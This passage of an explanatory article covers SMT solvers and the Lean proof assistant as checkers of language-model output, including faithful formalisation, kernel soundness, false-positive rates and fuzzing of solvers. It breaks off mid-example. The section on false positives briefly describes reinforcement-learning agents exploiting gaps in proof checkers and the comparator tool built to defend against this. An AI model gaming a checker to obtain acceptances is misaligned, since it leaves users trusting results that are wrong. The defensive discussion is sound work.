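# Solvers and proof assistants as checkers of language-model output, and the cost of formalisation

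## What solvers and proof assistants do, and how language models use them

Solvers and proof assistants are computer programs that check claims by fixed rules of logic. A solver automatically searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or shows that no such values exist. A proof assistant takes definitions, statements and proofs written as code and checks every step. Engineers have long used both to look for faults in hardware and software, and mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm proofs that are too long or intricate for a referee to check. Researchers have recently begun connecting both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

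Language models are connected to checkers because a model's output can sound confident and still be wrong. A checker, meaning any program whose acceptance people rely on, accepts a claim only if it follows from what was written down beforehand, regardless of how the claim sounds. That material must be in a language the checker can read, and in current systems a language model usually writes it too.

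### Solvers

*Z3* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2008) introduced the solver that recurs most often in this field. Z3 comes from Microsoft and is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Satisfying a set of formulas means finding values for the unknowns that make every formula true at once. A theory is a fixed set of rules about one kind of object, which ensures, for example, that the plus sign means addition. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a set of slides from the Z3 project, lists theories of arithmetic, arrays, strings and several other types.

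The user writes a script in SMT-LIB, a standard language in which the operator comes first, so "months is at least 12" becomes `(>= months 12)`. As Microsoft's *Basic Commands* explains, `declare-const` names an unknown and gives its type, `assert` adds a formula, and `check-sat` checks whether all the formulas can be true together. "Sat" means that some assignment of values makes every formula true, and "unsat" means that none does. After a "sat" result, `get-model` prints one such assignment. "Unknown" means that Z3 could not determine the answer, which can happen when formulas multiply unknowns together, when they range over infinitely many objects, or when time runs out.

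These verdicts concern whether formulas can hold together, not whether a claim is true or false, which often confuses newcomers. To check whether a claim follows from some assumptions, the user asserts the assumptions together with the negation of the claim. If Z3 returns "unsat", the assumptions cannot hold while the claim fails, so the claim follows. If Z3 returns "sat", the assignment it found is a counterexample. Asserting the claim itself would not settle the question, because "sat" would show only that the claim is possible under the assumptions. In symbols, *C* follows from *A* exactly when *A* ∧ ¬*C* is unsatisfiable. The Z3 tutorial *Propositional Logic* gives the general rule that a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

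### Proof assistants

A solver has to find its own way to a verdict, and for most of mathematics the search is hopeless. A proof assistant takes the proof from outside and only checks it. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leonardo de Moura, the co-author of Z3, introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete Lean theorem in three lines:

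```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The statement is everything on the first line between the name and `:=`. It says that for every natural number *n*, there is a *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*, which means that a number added to itself is even. The rest is the proof. The second line gives *n* itself as the required *k*, which leaves the smaller goal *n* + *n* = 2*n*. The third line proves this goal by calling `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic. If the second line had given *n* + 1 instead, the remaining goal would have been false, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

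Lines such as these are instructions for building a proof. Lean runs them to assemble a long expression that records every logical step. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that expression against the statement. Lean rests on type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof is much like a compiler's check that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number. Only the kernel decides whether a proof is accepted, so if a fault in `omega` produced a bad expression, the kernel would reject it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) concludes that neither the AI model that proposes a proof nor the search program around it therefore needs to be trustworthy.

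Most formal proofs build on theorems that have already been formalised. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, grew out of work that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began in 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it again.

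The definitions matter as much as the theorems. On its home page, the Lean project defines a prime as a number *n* above 1 that no *k* with 1 < *k* < *n* divides, and proves that there are infinitely many primes. If someone mistakenly wrote *k* ≤ *n* instead of *k* < *n*, no number would count as prime, because every number divides itself. The theorem would become unprovable, which someone would notice. But "every prime is even" would become provable, because there would be no primes to contradict it.

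### Formalisation and faithfulness

Formalisation means writing a statement, and where necessary its proof, in a language that a checker can read. When an AI system does this, researchers call it autoformalisation. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found that most of them define the task only loosely, as translation into a formal language. Their own definition adds a criterion of equivalence, which requires the formal expression to mean the same as the informal one in the respects that matter for the task. They separate this criterion from the practical tests for it, such as similarity to a reference translation or a reading by an expert, which is useful because these tests only approximate equivalence.

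A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one, even if it isn't a word-for-word rendering. One of the survey's examples of faithfulness is an olympiad problem from 1987, which is to prove that no function *f* on the non-negative integers satisfies *f*(*f*(*n*)) = *n* + 1987 for every *n*. In the equivalent formal version, such a function is assumed to exist and the goal is to prove "False".

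The opposite case is more troublesome. Naskręcki takes the claim that every prime above 2 is odd, and shows a Lean theorem named `primes_are_odd` that compiles. Its hypotheses are that *p* is prime and that *p* equals 4. No number meets both, so any conclusion follows, and the theorem gives no information about primes. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. The kernel works correctly, since the proof does establish the statement. The fault is in the statement, and the kernel does not check whether a statement matches its author's intention.

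### Two arrangements

Systems combine language models and checkers in two main ways. In the first, the model translates a problem into formulas and the solver finds the answer. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this. The model writes a complete SMT-LIB program, sends it to Z3, reads the verdict or error message, repairs the program if necessary, and gives a final answer. Training reduced the average number of solver calls from 4.10 to 2.52.

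A solver can catch errors that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a park where admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, any discount carries a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax is added at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. The direct calculation gives $35.75, which supports the chatbot's answer. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at 60 cents each and spend them as dollars on up to half of the admission, though this reduces the discount to 25%. The solver found a counterexample with 15 credits, which brings the total to about $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 had both judged the chatbot's answer correct, with plausible reasoning. The solver's search covers all the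 combinations, so it finds this one as long as the formulas include the clause about credits.

In the second arrangement, the model writes both the formal statement and the proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. The model usually works in a loop, proposing a step, getting back either the remaining goal or an error from Lean, and trying again. Naskręcki divides the work into two tasks that fail in different ways. Finding a proof for a fixed statement is a search problem, and each attempt takes little compute to check. The other task is writing a formal statement that means the same as the informal one, which the kernel cannot check.

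A reader who relies on a solver's answer must trust the whole translation, including every rule, every fact and the question itself. With a proof assistant, the reader has to examine only the statement and the definitions it depends on, wherever the proof came from. The model can do little harm if a person wrote the statement and definitions, but if the model wrote them, the problem of `primes_are_odd` can recur. A solver's "sat" comes with a counterexample that a person can inspect, whereas the kernel's rejection shows only that this proof does not work, and the statement may still be true.

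### A leave policy, worked through

Consider an employer with the rule "employees with at least 12 months' service may take leave unless on probation". A chatbot has given two answers to staff: that Ana, who has 14 months' service and is not on probation, may take leave, and that Ben, who is on probation, may not. A model translates the rule as follows:

```
(declare-const months Int)
(declare-const probation Bool)
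(declare-const leave Bool)
(assert (=> (and (>= months 12) (not probation)) leave))
```

The arrow `=>` stands for "if … then". The names are only for the human reader. Z3 would return the same verdicts if `leave` were called `x`.

For Ana, the script adds the two facts about her and then the negation of the chatbot's claim:

```
(assert (= months 14))
(assert (not probation))
(assert (not leave))
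(check-sat)        ; unsat
```

The last assertion makes `leave` false, so the rule can hold only if its condition is also false. Since Ana is not on probation, `(>= months 12)` would have to be false, but `months` is 14. No assignment satisfies all the assertions, so Z3 returns "unsat", which means the claim about Ana follows from the rule and the facts.

Ben gets a fresh copy of the rule. The claim is that he may not take leave, so its negation is that he may:

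```
(assert probation)
(assert leave)
(check-sat)        ; sat
```

Z3 finds an assignment, for instance `months` = 0 with `probation` and `leave` both true, so the chatbot's answer about Ben does not follow. An "if … then" formula with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion, as the truth table in University of Maryland lecture slides shows. The formula therefore guarantees leave for people who meet the condition but doesn't determine whether anyone else gets it. The opposite claim does not follow either, since a second query with `(not leave)` in place of `leave` also returns "sat".

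The employer probably meant more than that. If the rule gives the only way to qualify, the right connective is "if and only if", which SMT-LIB writes as an equality between truth values:

```
(assert (= leave (and (>= months 12) (not probation))))
```

Now Ben's probation makes the right-hand side false, so `leave` must be false, the negated claim contradicts it, and Z3 returns "unsat". The answer about Ben follows. The sentence in the handbook has not changed, and neither have the facts. (There is also a reading in between, which keeps the original formula and adds that probation rules out leave. It settles Ben's case too, but leaves open whether someone with three months' service might qualify on other grounds.)

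A smaller mistake affects a third employee, Cara, who has exactly 12 months' service and is not on probation. Suppose the model writes `(> months 12)`, "more than 12", when her employer's rule is "at least 12". This mistake is easy to make and hard to see. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbot answers. The service's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, uses a very similar parental-leave rule with "more than 12 months", for which `>` is correct. The table gives the status of each claim under the four possible formulas. "Open" means that neither the claim nor its negation follows.

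| Formula for the rule | "Ana may" | "Ben may not" | "Cara may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| if, at least 12 | follows | open | follows |
| if and only if, at least 12 | follows | follows | follows |
| if, more than 12 | follows | open | open |
| if and only if, more than 12 | follows | follows | contradicted |

Ana's claim follows in every row, so a test on typical employees would not reveal any error. In the last row, the solver would reject a correct answer to Cara and approve, with a valid derivation, the false answer that she may not take leave. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when the translation is unfaithful, the solver can make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

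Which error is worse depends on how the formula is used. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, observe that models often turn one sentence into several formulas that are not equivalent, and they ask what each formula is good for. A formula that people rely on must be no stronger than what the author intended. The plain "if" formula meets this requirement whether the employer meant "if" or "if and only if", and its only drawback is that it leaves Ben's question open. A formula that people enforce must not allow anything the author would forbid. If the payroll system used the same "if" formula to screen leave records, it would accept a record of Ben on leave, and it would miss a violation if the employer meant "if and only if".

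A solver can help find such differences. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model formalise a rule, translate the formula back into English and formalise the English again. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas can ever differ in truth value. For the "if" formulas with "at least 12" and "more than 12", it would return a situation in which they differ, with exactly 12 months, no probation and no leave. But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. A model that wrote "more than 12" at the start could translate it back accurately as "more than 12 months", arrive at the same formula and pass the test. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

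The value of this arrangement therefore depends on the answers to three questions. What does an acceptance guarantee, given that the software checks only the formal text and may itself contain errors? How often is the translation faithful, in handbooks and statutes as well as in mathematics? And how many people and how much time and computation does formalisation take? These requirements have changed a great deal. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work, by Hales's figures, while Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

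## What theory guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

When a checker accepts a claim, the only guarantee is that the formal claim follows from the formal assumptions. Logicians define "follows" using models. A model of a set of formulas (unrelated to language models) is any situation, real or imagined, in which all of them are true. The assignments that Z3 prints after "sat" are small models. A claim *C* follows from assumptions *A*, written *A* ⊨ *C*, if *C* is true in every model of *A*.

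A proof is a different kind of thing. It is a finite list of formulas in which each one is either an assumption or comes from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *A* ⊢ *C* means that such a list leads from *A* to *C*. Nobody can inspect every model, since there are usually infinitely many, but anybody can inspect a finite list. Two properties connect proofs with models:

- Soundness: if *A* ⊢ *C*, then *A* ⊨ *C*. Whatever the rules prove from the assumptions holds in every model of them.
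- Completeness: if *A* ⊨ *C*, then *A* ⊢ *C*. Whatever holds in every model of the assumptions has a proof from them.

Logicians usually show soundness one rule at a time. For example, the rule that derives *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*" preserves truth, because *Q* is true in any model where both premises are true. If every rule preserves truth, then every line of a proof, including the last, is true in every model of the assumptions.

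Completeness is harder to prove. Kurt Gödel proved it in 1929 for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some" in which mathematicians usually state set theory. This result is compatible with his more famous incompleteness theorem of 1931. Under that theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers elementary arithmetic leaves some sentence neither provable nor refutable. In first-order logic, that sentence is true in some models of the axioms and false in others, so it does not follow from them and completeness does not require a proof of it.

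A sound checker has no false positives, in the sense that it never accepts a formal claim that does not follow from the formal assumptions. It may have any number of false negatives, where it rejects a claim that does follow, and a program that rejected everything would still be sound.

### Why right claims can go undecided

A class of questions is decidable if some program always stops with the correct answer to any question in the class. Arithmetic on whole numbers is decidable as long as the formulas never multiply two unknowns. Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure for this fragment, now called Presburger arithmetic, in 1929. The theorem `double_even` belongs to it, because 2*k* is *k* + *k*. The procedure removes the words "every" and "some" one at a time until only statements about particular numbers remain, which a program can calculate. For example, it turns "some *k* satisfies *n*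 = 2*k*" into "2 divides *n*". However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any such procedure can be slow, because on the worst formulas the number of steps must grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Once formulas may multiply unknowns, no such program exists. This is true even of single equations, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 by completing a proof that others had begun. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For any computer program, one can construct an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. (Over the real numbers, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that handles addition and multiplication together. A user who declares an unknown as `Real`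 instead of `Int` may therefore turn an undecidable kind of question into a decidable one, though it is then a different question.)

A program can search for integer solutions to *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 33 by trying all triples in order of size. It will eventually find a solution if one exists and will run forever if none does, but an observer cannot tell which case holds just from the fact that it is still running. Mathematicians searched from the 1950s until 2019, when Andrew Booker found the solution *x* = 8866128975287528, *y* = −8778405442862239, *z* = −2736111468807040. Until then, a solver with a time limit would probably have returned "unknown" for the true claim that a solution exists. Such a false negative does little harm as long as the surrounding software does not treat "unknown" as acceptance.

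### Finding a proof and checking one

Booker's search ran on a computing cluster for about three weeks. Confirming the result only requires cubing three numbers and adding them, which a person could do on paper. Proofs are also harder to find than to check. If a search has 10 options at each step, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, while a checker only compares 20 steps with the rules. Real searches are harder still, because some steps require inventing an object, such as the *k* in `double_even`, from what may be infinitely many candidates.

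Checking a proof requires no invention, but it takes computing resources. When Anthropic asked for an outside review of its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the reviewer's own machine ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean.

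Booker's three numbers are a certificate, a record that lets a second, simpler program confirm an answer without repeating the search. A solver's certificate for "sat" is the satisfying assignment, but for "unsat" it must be a log of the reasoning that rules out every assignment. The second program also needs the statement that the certificate is supposed to prove. In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course text built around a toy prover for arithmetic, for example, the command that ends a proof passes the kernel both the complete proof and the goal as the user first stated it. The kernel can still reject the proof when no open goals remain on screen, because the proof may contain a gap or prove an easier formula.

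### Two designs for a kernel

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, which comes from the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, by storing each proof in full, in steps so elementary that a small independent program can check them. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, a sceptic can write their own checker and then has to trust only that program and the logic. Lean follows this design, using a tool called an exporter to write out its proofs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people building such checkers, users don't have to trust even the exporter, because the external program checks whatever it receives and then displays the statements for the user to compare.

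Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* dates Robin Milner's proof checker LCF, built at Stanford, to 1972. Memory for stored proofs was scarce because the laboratory's computer could address little more than a megabyte and dozens of researchers shared it. For the successor system in Edinburgh, Milner had the program keep the theorems and discard the proofs. The programming language has a protected type called "theorem", and only a small module, the kernel, can create values of that type. The kernel provides the axioms as values and the inference rules as functions. One function takes the theorems "if *P* then *Q*" and *P* and returns the theorem *Q*. The search code outside the kernel may be long and faulty, but any theorem it obtains must have been derived from the axioms by the rules. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, says that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL still rests on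 this idea. Because the proofs are discarded, a sceptic has no certificate to check and has to trust the kernel.

The two camps still disagree. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. Paulson also argues that type theories with stored proofs tend to build complicated machinery into the kernel, such as general definitions of data types. Isabelle derives the same machinery from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in that machinery cannot produce a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, defends independent checking by pointing out that a false proof that got past two Lean checkers in July 2026 had to exploit a different bug in each. Paulson's lack of examples is weak evidence against independent checking, because few kernel errors are known and, until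 recently, hardly anyone was producing proofs designed to exploit them. The argument about kernel size is stronger, and it applies whether or not a system stores its proofs.

Both designs keep the critical code small so that a person can read it. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, recalls J Moore's remark that an early prover's code was longer than nearly all the proofs it had checked put together, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. Pollack argues that if the checker is short, people can come to believe a long formal proof by understanding a short program, much as a mathematician comes to believe an ordinary proof by understanding it. Pollack was answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had objected in 1979 that people could only accept machine-checked proofs blindly or not at all.

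### What the consistency of Lean rests on

Even a perfect kernel could accept a proof of "False" if the rules it enforces are inconsistent. Type theory began as a defence against this danger. Hales explains that it makes Bertrand Russell's paradoxical set of all sets that do not contain themselves a syntax error. That removes one known paradox but does not show that there are no others.

The usual way to show that a theory has no proof of "False" is to build a model of it. In *Sets in Types, Types in Sets*, Werner (1997) built one for the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, the theory from which Lean's derives, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The model interprets each type as a set and each function type as the set of all functions between two sets. A true proposition becomes a set with exactly one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. Werner shows that whenever the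 rules give an expression *t* the type *T*, the set for *t* is an element of the set for *T*. A proof of "False" would therefore be an element of the empty set, so no such proof exists.

The model needs inaccessible cardinals, which ZFC does not provide. To avoid Russell's paradox, the theory arranges its types in levels called universes, each of which is an object in the next. The set that stands for a universe must be so large that forming function sets never leads out of it, which requires an inaccessible cardinal. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size that cannot be reached from smaller ones: the set of all subsets of a smaller set is still smaller, and so is the union of fewer than that many smaller sets. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* cites the same author's 2019 proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is.

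The result is conditional because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory that covers elementary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove its own consistency. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that plain ZFC is consistent, but that proof relies on the additional assumption that the cardinal exists. Justifying this assumption in a stronger theory would raise the same question about that theory. Even if a theory proved its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. The remaining evidence is that mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. If a contradiction in set theory made Lean inconsistent, it would also undermine much other mathematics.

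Carneiro's 2019 proof covers Lean 3. Lean 4 added nested inductive types, which are data types defined through other data types that contain them, and a rule that two records with the same fields are equal. Carneiro says the old proof therefore no longer applies directly, although later work covers some of the changes. According to de Moura, the new proof under way in the lean4lean project did not yet cover inductive types in August 2026.

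Mathematicians also want more than consistency. If ZFC is consistent, then by the same theorem of Gödel's it remains consistent with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", yet the resulting theory proves a falsehood. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use this example to ask whether a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should convince someone who believes in ZFC and infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. They prove that it should, because any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's theory, as Carneiro formalised it, exactly when it has one in that set theory. The result also covers statements about many particular functions on the real numbers, but not statements about all functions on the real numbers.

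### Why false positives must be extremely rare

A very accurate checker with some false positives would be much less useful than one with none. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, it accepts all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, although the checker judged 99% of the answers correctly.

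In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right and the checker accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table gives this share for several values.

| Answers that are right | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
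| 0.1% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

The harder the problem, the smaller the share of right answers, and the less an acceptance by a fallible checker is worth.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer, unless the checker's false-positive rate is exactly zero. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 independent wrong attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it exceeds 99%. False negatives do far less harm. If a model is right 1% of the time, a checker that rejected half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones would raise the expected number of attempts from 100 to 200, but every accepted answer would still be correct.

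A system trained to obtain acceptances is a greater risk than independent attempts because it will return to any gap it finds. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) expects reinforcement learning agents, which learn from reward, to exploit every shortcut. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attacks and recommends a tool called comparator for both. A trusted person writes a file with the statement and its definitions. Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes several independently written kernels. When Lean users discussed such a tool, Rute (2025) wanted the developers to treat any wrong acceptance like a kernel bug, as something shocking to fix quickly.

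### A bound for the whole chain

What a user wants to know is how often an accepted claim is wrong in its original, informal sense, meaning that it does not follow from the handbook or the mathematical definitions. Suppose that the translation of the assumptions and the claim is faithful, and that the checker has not erred. Then the formal claim follows from the formal assumptions, and the informal claim follows from the informal ones. So whenever an accepted claim is wrong, either the translation was unfaithful or the checker erred, or both. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

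P(wrong | accepted) ≤ P(unfaithful | accepted) + P(checker erred | accepted).

The bound holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. It is only an upper limit, because a claim is sometimes right even when its translation is bad. It also leaves out mistakes in the source, such as an outdated handbook.

If 4% of accepted claims have unfaithful translations and the checker errs on one accepted claim in a million, the bound is 4.0001%. A perfect checker would reduce it to 4%. The checker's error rate includes faults in everything from the logic to the hardware. The Lean Language Reference lists the faults that are still possible after comparator has run, including a bug that all the kernels share and a flaw in the sandbox that isolates untrusted code.

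Both probabilities are conditional on acceptance, and this matters most for translation. For example, a translator might produce 1,000 translations of true theorems, 100 of them unfaithful, and a prover might prove 180 of the 900 faithful ones. The translator's error rate is 10%, but the unfaithful share of the accepted statements also depends on how many of the unfaithful ones the prover proves. If most of those are false, it might prove 5, and the share is 5 in 185, under 3%. If most are too easy, it might prove 80, and the share is 80 in 260, or 31%.

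Both kinds of mistake occur. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers for *n* ≥ 3. The Lean version is false because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will. The theorem `primes_are_odd`, which sets its prime equal to 4, is a mistake of the other kind, and a prover would prove it at once.

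### Why no solver can remove the translation error

A solver can compare a formula with another formula but not with a sentence, because the sentence has no formal meaning until someone assigns one, and that assignment is itself a translation that may be unfaithful. Pollack argued in 1997 that a machine can determine whether a file contains a valid derivation, but only a person can judge whether the derived formula means Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack allows one exception, in a distant future when mathematicians state new conjectures formally from the start and no translation is needed.

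Whoever makes that judgement may have to read a great many definitions. The startup Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and describes the existence of a proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

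Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They rank problems by the number of nested limits a computation needs to reach the answer. Turing's halting problem needs one, because a program can answer "does not stop" and correct itself if the other program ever stops. Its answer is eventually right, though nobody may know when that point has been reached. Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, cannot be done with any finite number of nested limits. As with other undecidable problems, the result rules out a method that works on every text, but it gives no error rate for ordinary texts. Human translators have no general method either, but they can ask the author what a sentence means.

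Bastounis and colleagues also warn that a written proof may be wrong even if an AI system translates it into Lean with a faithful statement of the theorem and the kernel accepts the result. Acceptance establishes the theorem, but the system may have repaired or replaced the written argument during translation.

### Contradictory assumptions

Translating each sentence faithfully is not always enough, because the sentences may contradict each other when taken literally. Suppose a shop's policy states that every item returned within 30 days is refunded, and that sale items are not refunded. These rules contradict each other when a customer returns a sale item after 10 days.

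```
(declare-const days Int)
(declare-const sale Bool)
(declare-const refund Bool)
(assert (=> (<= days 30) refund))
(assert (=> sale (not refund)))
(check-sat)        ; sat
(assert (= days 10))
(assert sale)
(check-sat)        ; unsat
```

When the assumptions contradict each other, Z3 returns "unsat" even before anyone asserts the negation of a claim, and adding the negation cannot make the formulas satisfiable again. Z3 will therefore confirm that the customer gets a refund, that the customer gets no refund, and any other claim. If "refund" is true, then "refund or *M*" is true for any *M*, and since "not refund" is also true, *M* must be true. Contradictory assumptions have no models, so every claim is vacuously true in all of them, and Z3's answer is sound but useless.

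The remedy is to run `check-sat` on the assumptions alone and to distrust any proof from them if the result is "unsat". Testing the rules once is not enough, because the rules in the example are consistent by themselves and produce a contradiction only when the facts of a particular case are added. A human reader would take the sale rule as an exception to the refund rule, and the formulas need to encode that exception.

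In Lean, a contradiction can enter through an axiom or through the hypotheses of a theorem. The placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof, uses an axiom that can prove anything, as Lean's documentation warns. The command `#print axioms` reveals that axiom, but it does not reveal contradictory hypotheses such as "*p* is prime and *p* = 4", because they are part of the statement and not axioms. Exhibiting an object that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they are consistent, but finding one can be difficult. Naskręcki describes a project in which some corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has yet shown to hold in any case, so they are valid but possibly vacuous. A theorem whose hypotheses can be satisfied may still be too narrow. If the hypothesis in `primes_are_odd` were *p* = 3 instead of *p* = 4, an example would exist, but the theorem would cover only one prime.

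## Tests of the checkers: errors found in Z3, Lean and other systems

Soundness theorems cover rules of inference, but a program can implement sound rules incorrectly. Researchers therefore test solvers and proof assistants by trying to make them accept something false. They found many soundness bugs in solvers around 2020, and AI models helped find a cluster of them in proof assistants in 2026.

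For a solver, the worst mistake is a wrong "unsat". In the leave example, "unsat" approves the chatbot's answer about Ana, so a wrong "unsat" would approve a false answer. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "critical" only for this error, partly because it is so hard to notice. A wrong "unsat" normally leaves nothing to inspect, whereas a solver that wrongly returns "sat" can also print an assignment, and anyone can put the values into the formulas and see that they fail.

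### Fuzzing the solvers

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. To catch a wrong verdict, the tester has to know the right one, which is what the solver is supposed to work out. Mansur and colleagues' tool STORM avoids this problem by choosing the solution first. It takes an existing formula, picks values for the unknowns and works out which parts of the formula those values make true. For the leave policy, it might pick 14 months and no probation, so that "months is at least 12" is true and "probation" is false. STORM joins such parts at random with "and" and "not" and keeps track of whether each result is true. It then asserts the true results and the negations of the false ones. The chosen values satisfy every assertion, so the right verdict is "sat" and any "unsat" is an error.

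Mansur and colleagues ran STORM on seven established solvers and found 29 critical bugs in three of them. One was in the part of Z3 that handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, which a rule such as "at least 12 months" needs. Another had been in one of Z3's string solvers for a long time, although other researchers had built fuzzers specifically for strings. The generated formulas were realistic enough that, when one exposed a fault in Z3, the developer responsible thought it came from a tool they had written for their doctorate.

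Winterer, Zhang and Su found far more bugs with a simpler method in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). They replaced operators in existing formulas with others that accept the same types. In `(>= months 12)`, for example, `>=` could become `=` or `<`, but not `+`, because an assertion has to be true or false. Nobody knows the right verdict on the altered formula, so their tool, OpFuzz, gives the formula to both Z3 and another solver, CVC4. If one returns "sat" and the other "unsat", one of them is wrong.

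OpFuzz has only 212 lines of code. In a year of testing, Winterer and colleagues reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819 and fixed 685. Of the confirmed bugs, 184 were soundness bugs (157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4), and 125 of these occurred with the solvers' default settings. Most of the other confirmed bugs were crashes, invalid assignments and similar faults. Not all 184 soundness bugs were critical in Mansur's sense, because Winterer and colleagues also count a wrong "sat" as a soundness bug. Comparing two solvers misses any error that both make.

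By 2025 the solvers had many new features that the older fuzzers did not cover. Researchers had asked language models for test formulas, but about half were invalid. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead gives a model the solvers' documentation and has it write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. If the solvers cannot parse a sample of 20 pieces, Once4All returns the error messages to the model so that it can repair its program, for up to 10 rounds. Once4All then fits the pieces into the skeletons of existing formulas and compares the verdicts of Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4. It uses the language model only at the start, which keeps the overhead low. Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Four were soundness bugs.

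These counts are not error rates, because a fuzzer tries as many odd formulas as it can. The developers have also fixed most of the bugs it found. Someone who asks Z3 about a dozen rules on leave is unlikely to hit such a bug, though nobody has measured how unlikely. But solver bugs are still being found. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports wrong "unsat" verdicts from four solvers, including Z3.

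### Certificates for "unsat"

If a solver writes a certificate with its verdict, a user no longer has to trust the solver, only the program that checks the certificate. Philipp gives a small example with two unknowns, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

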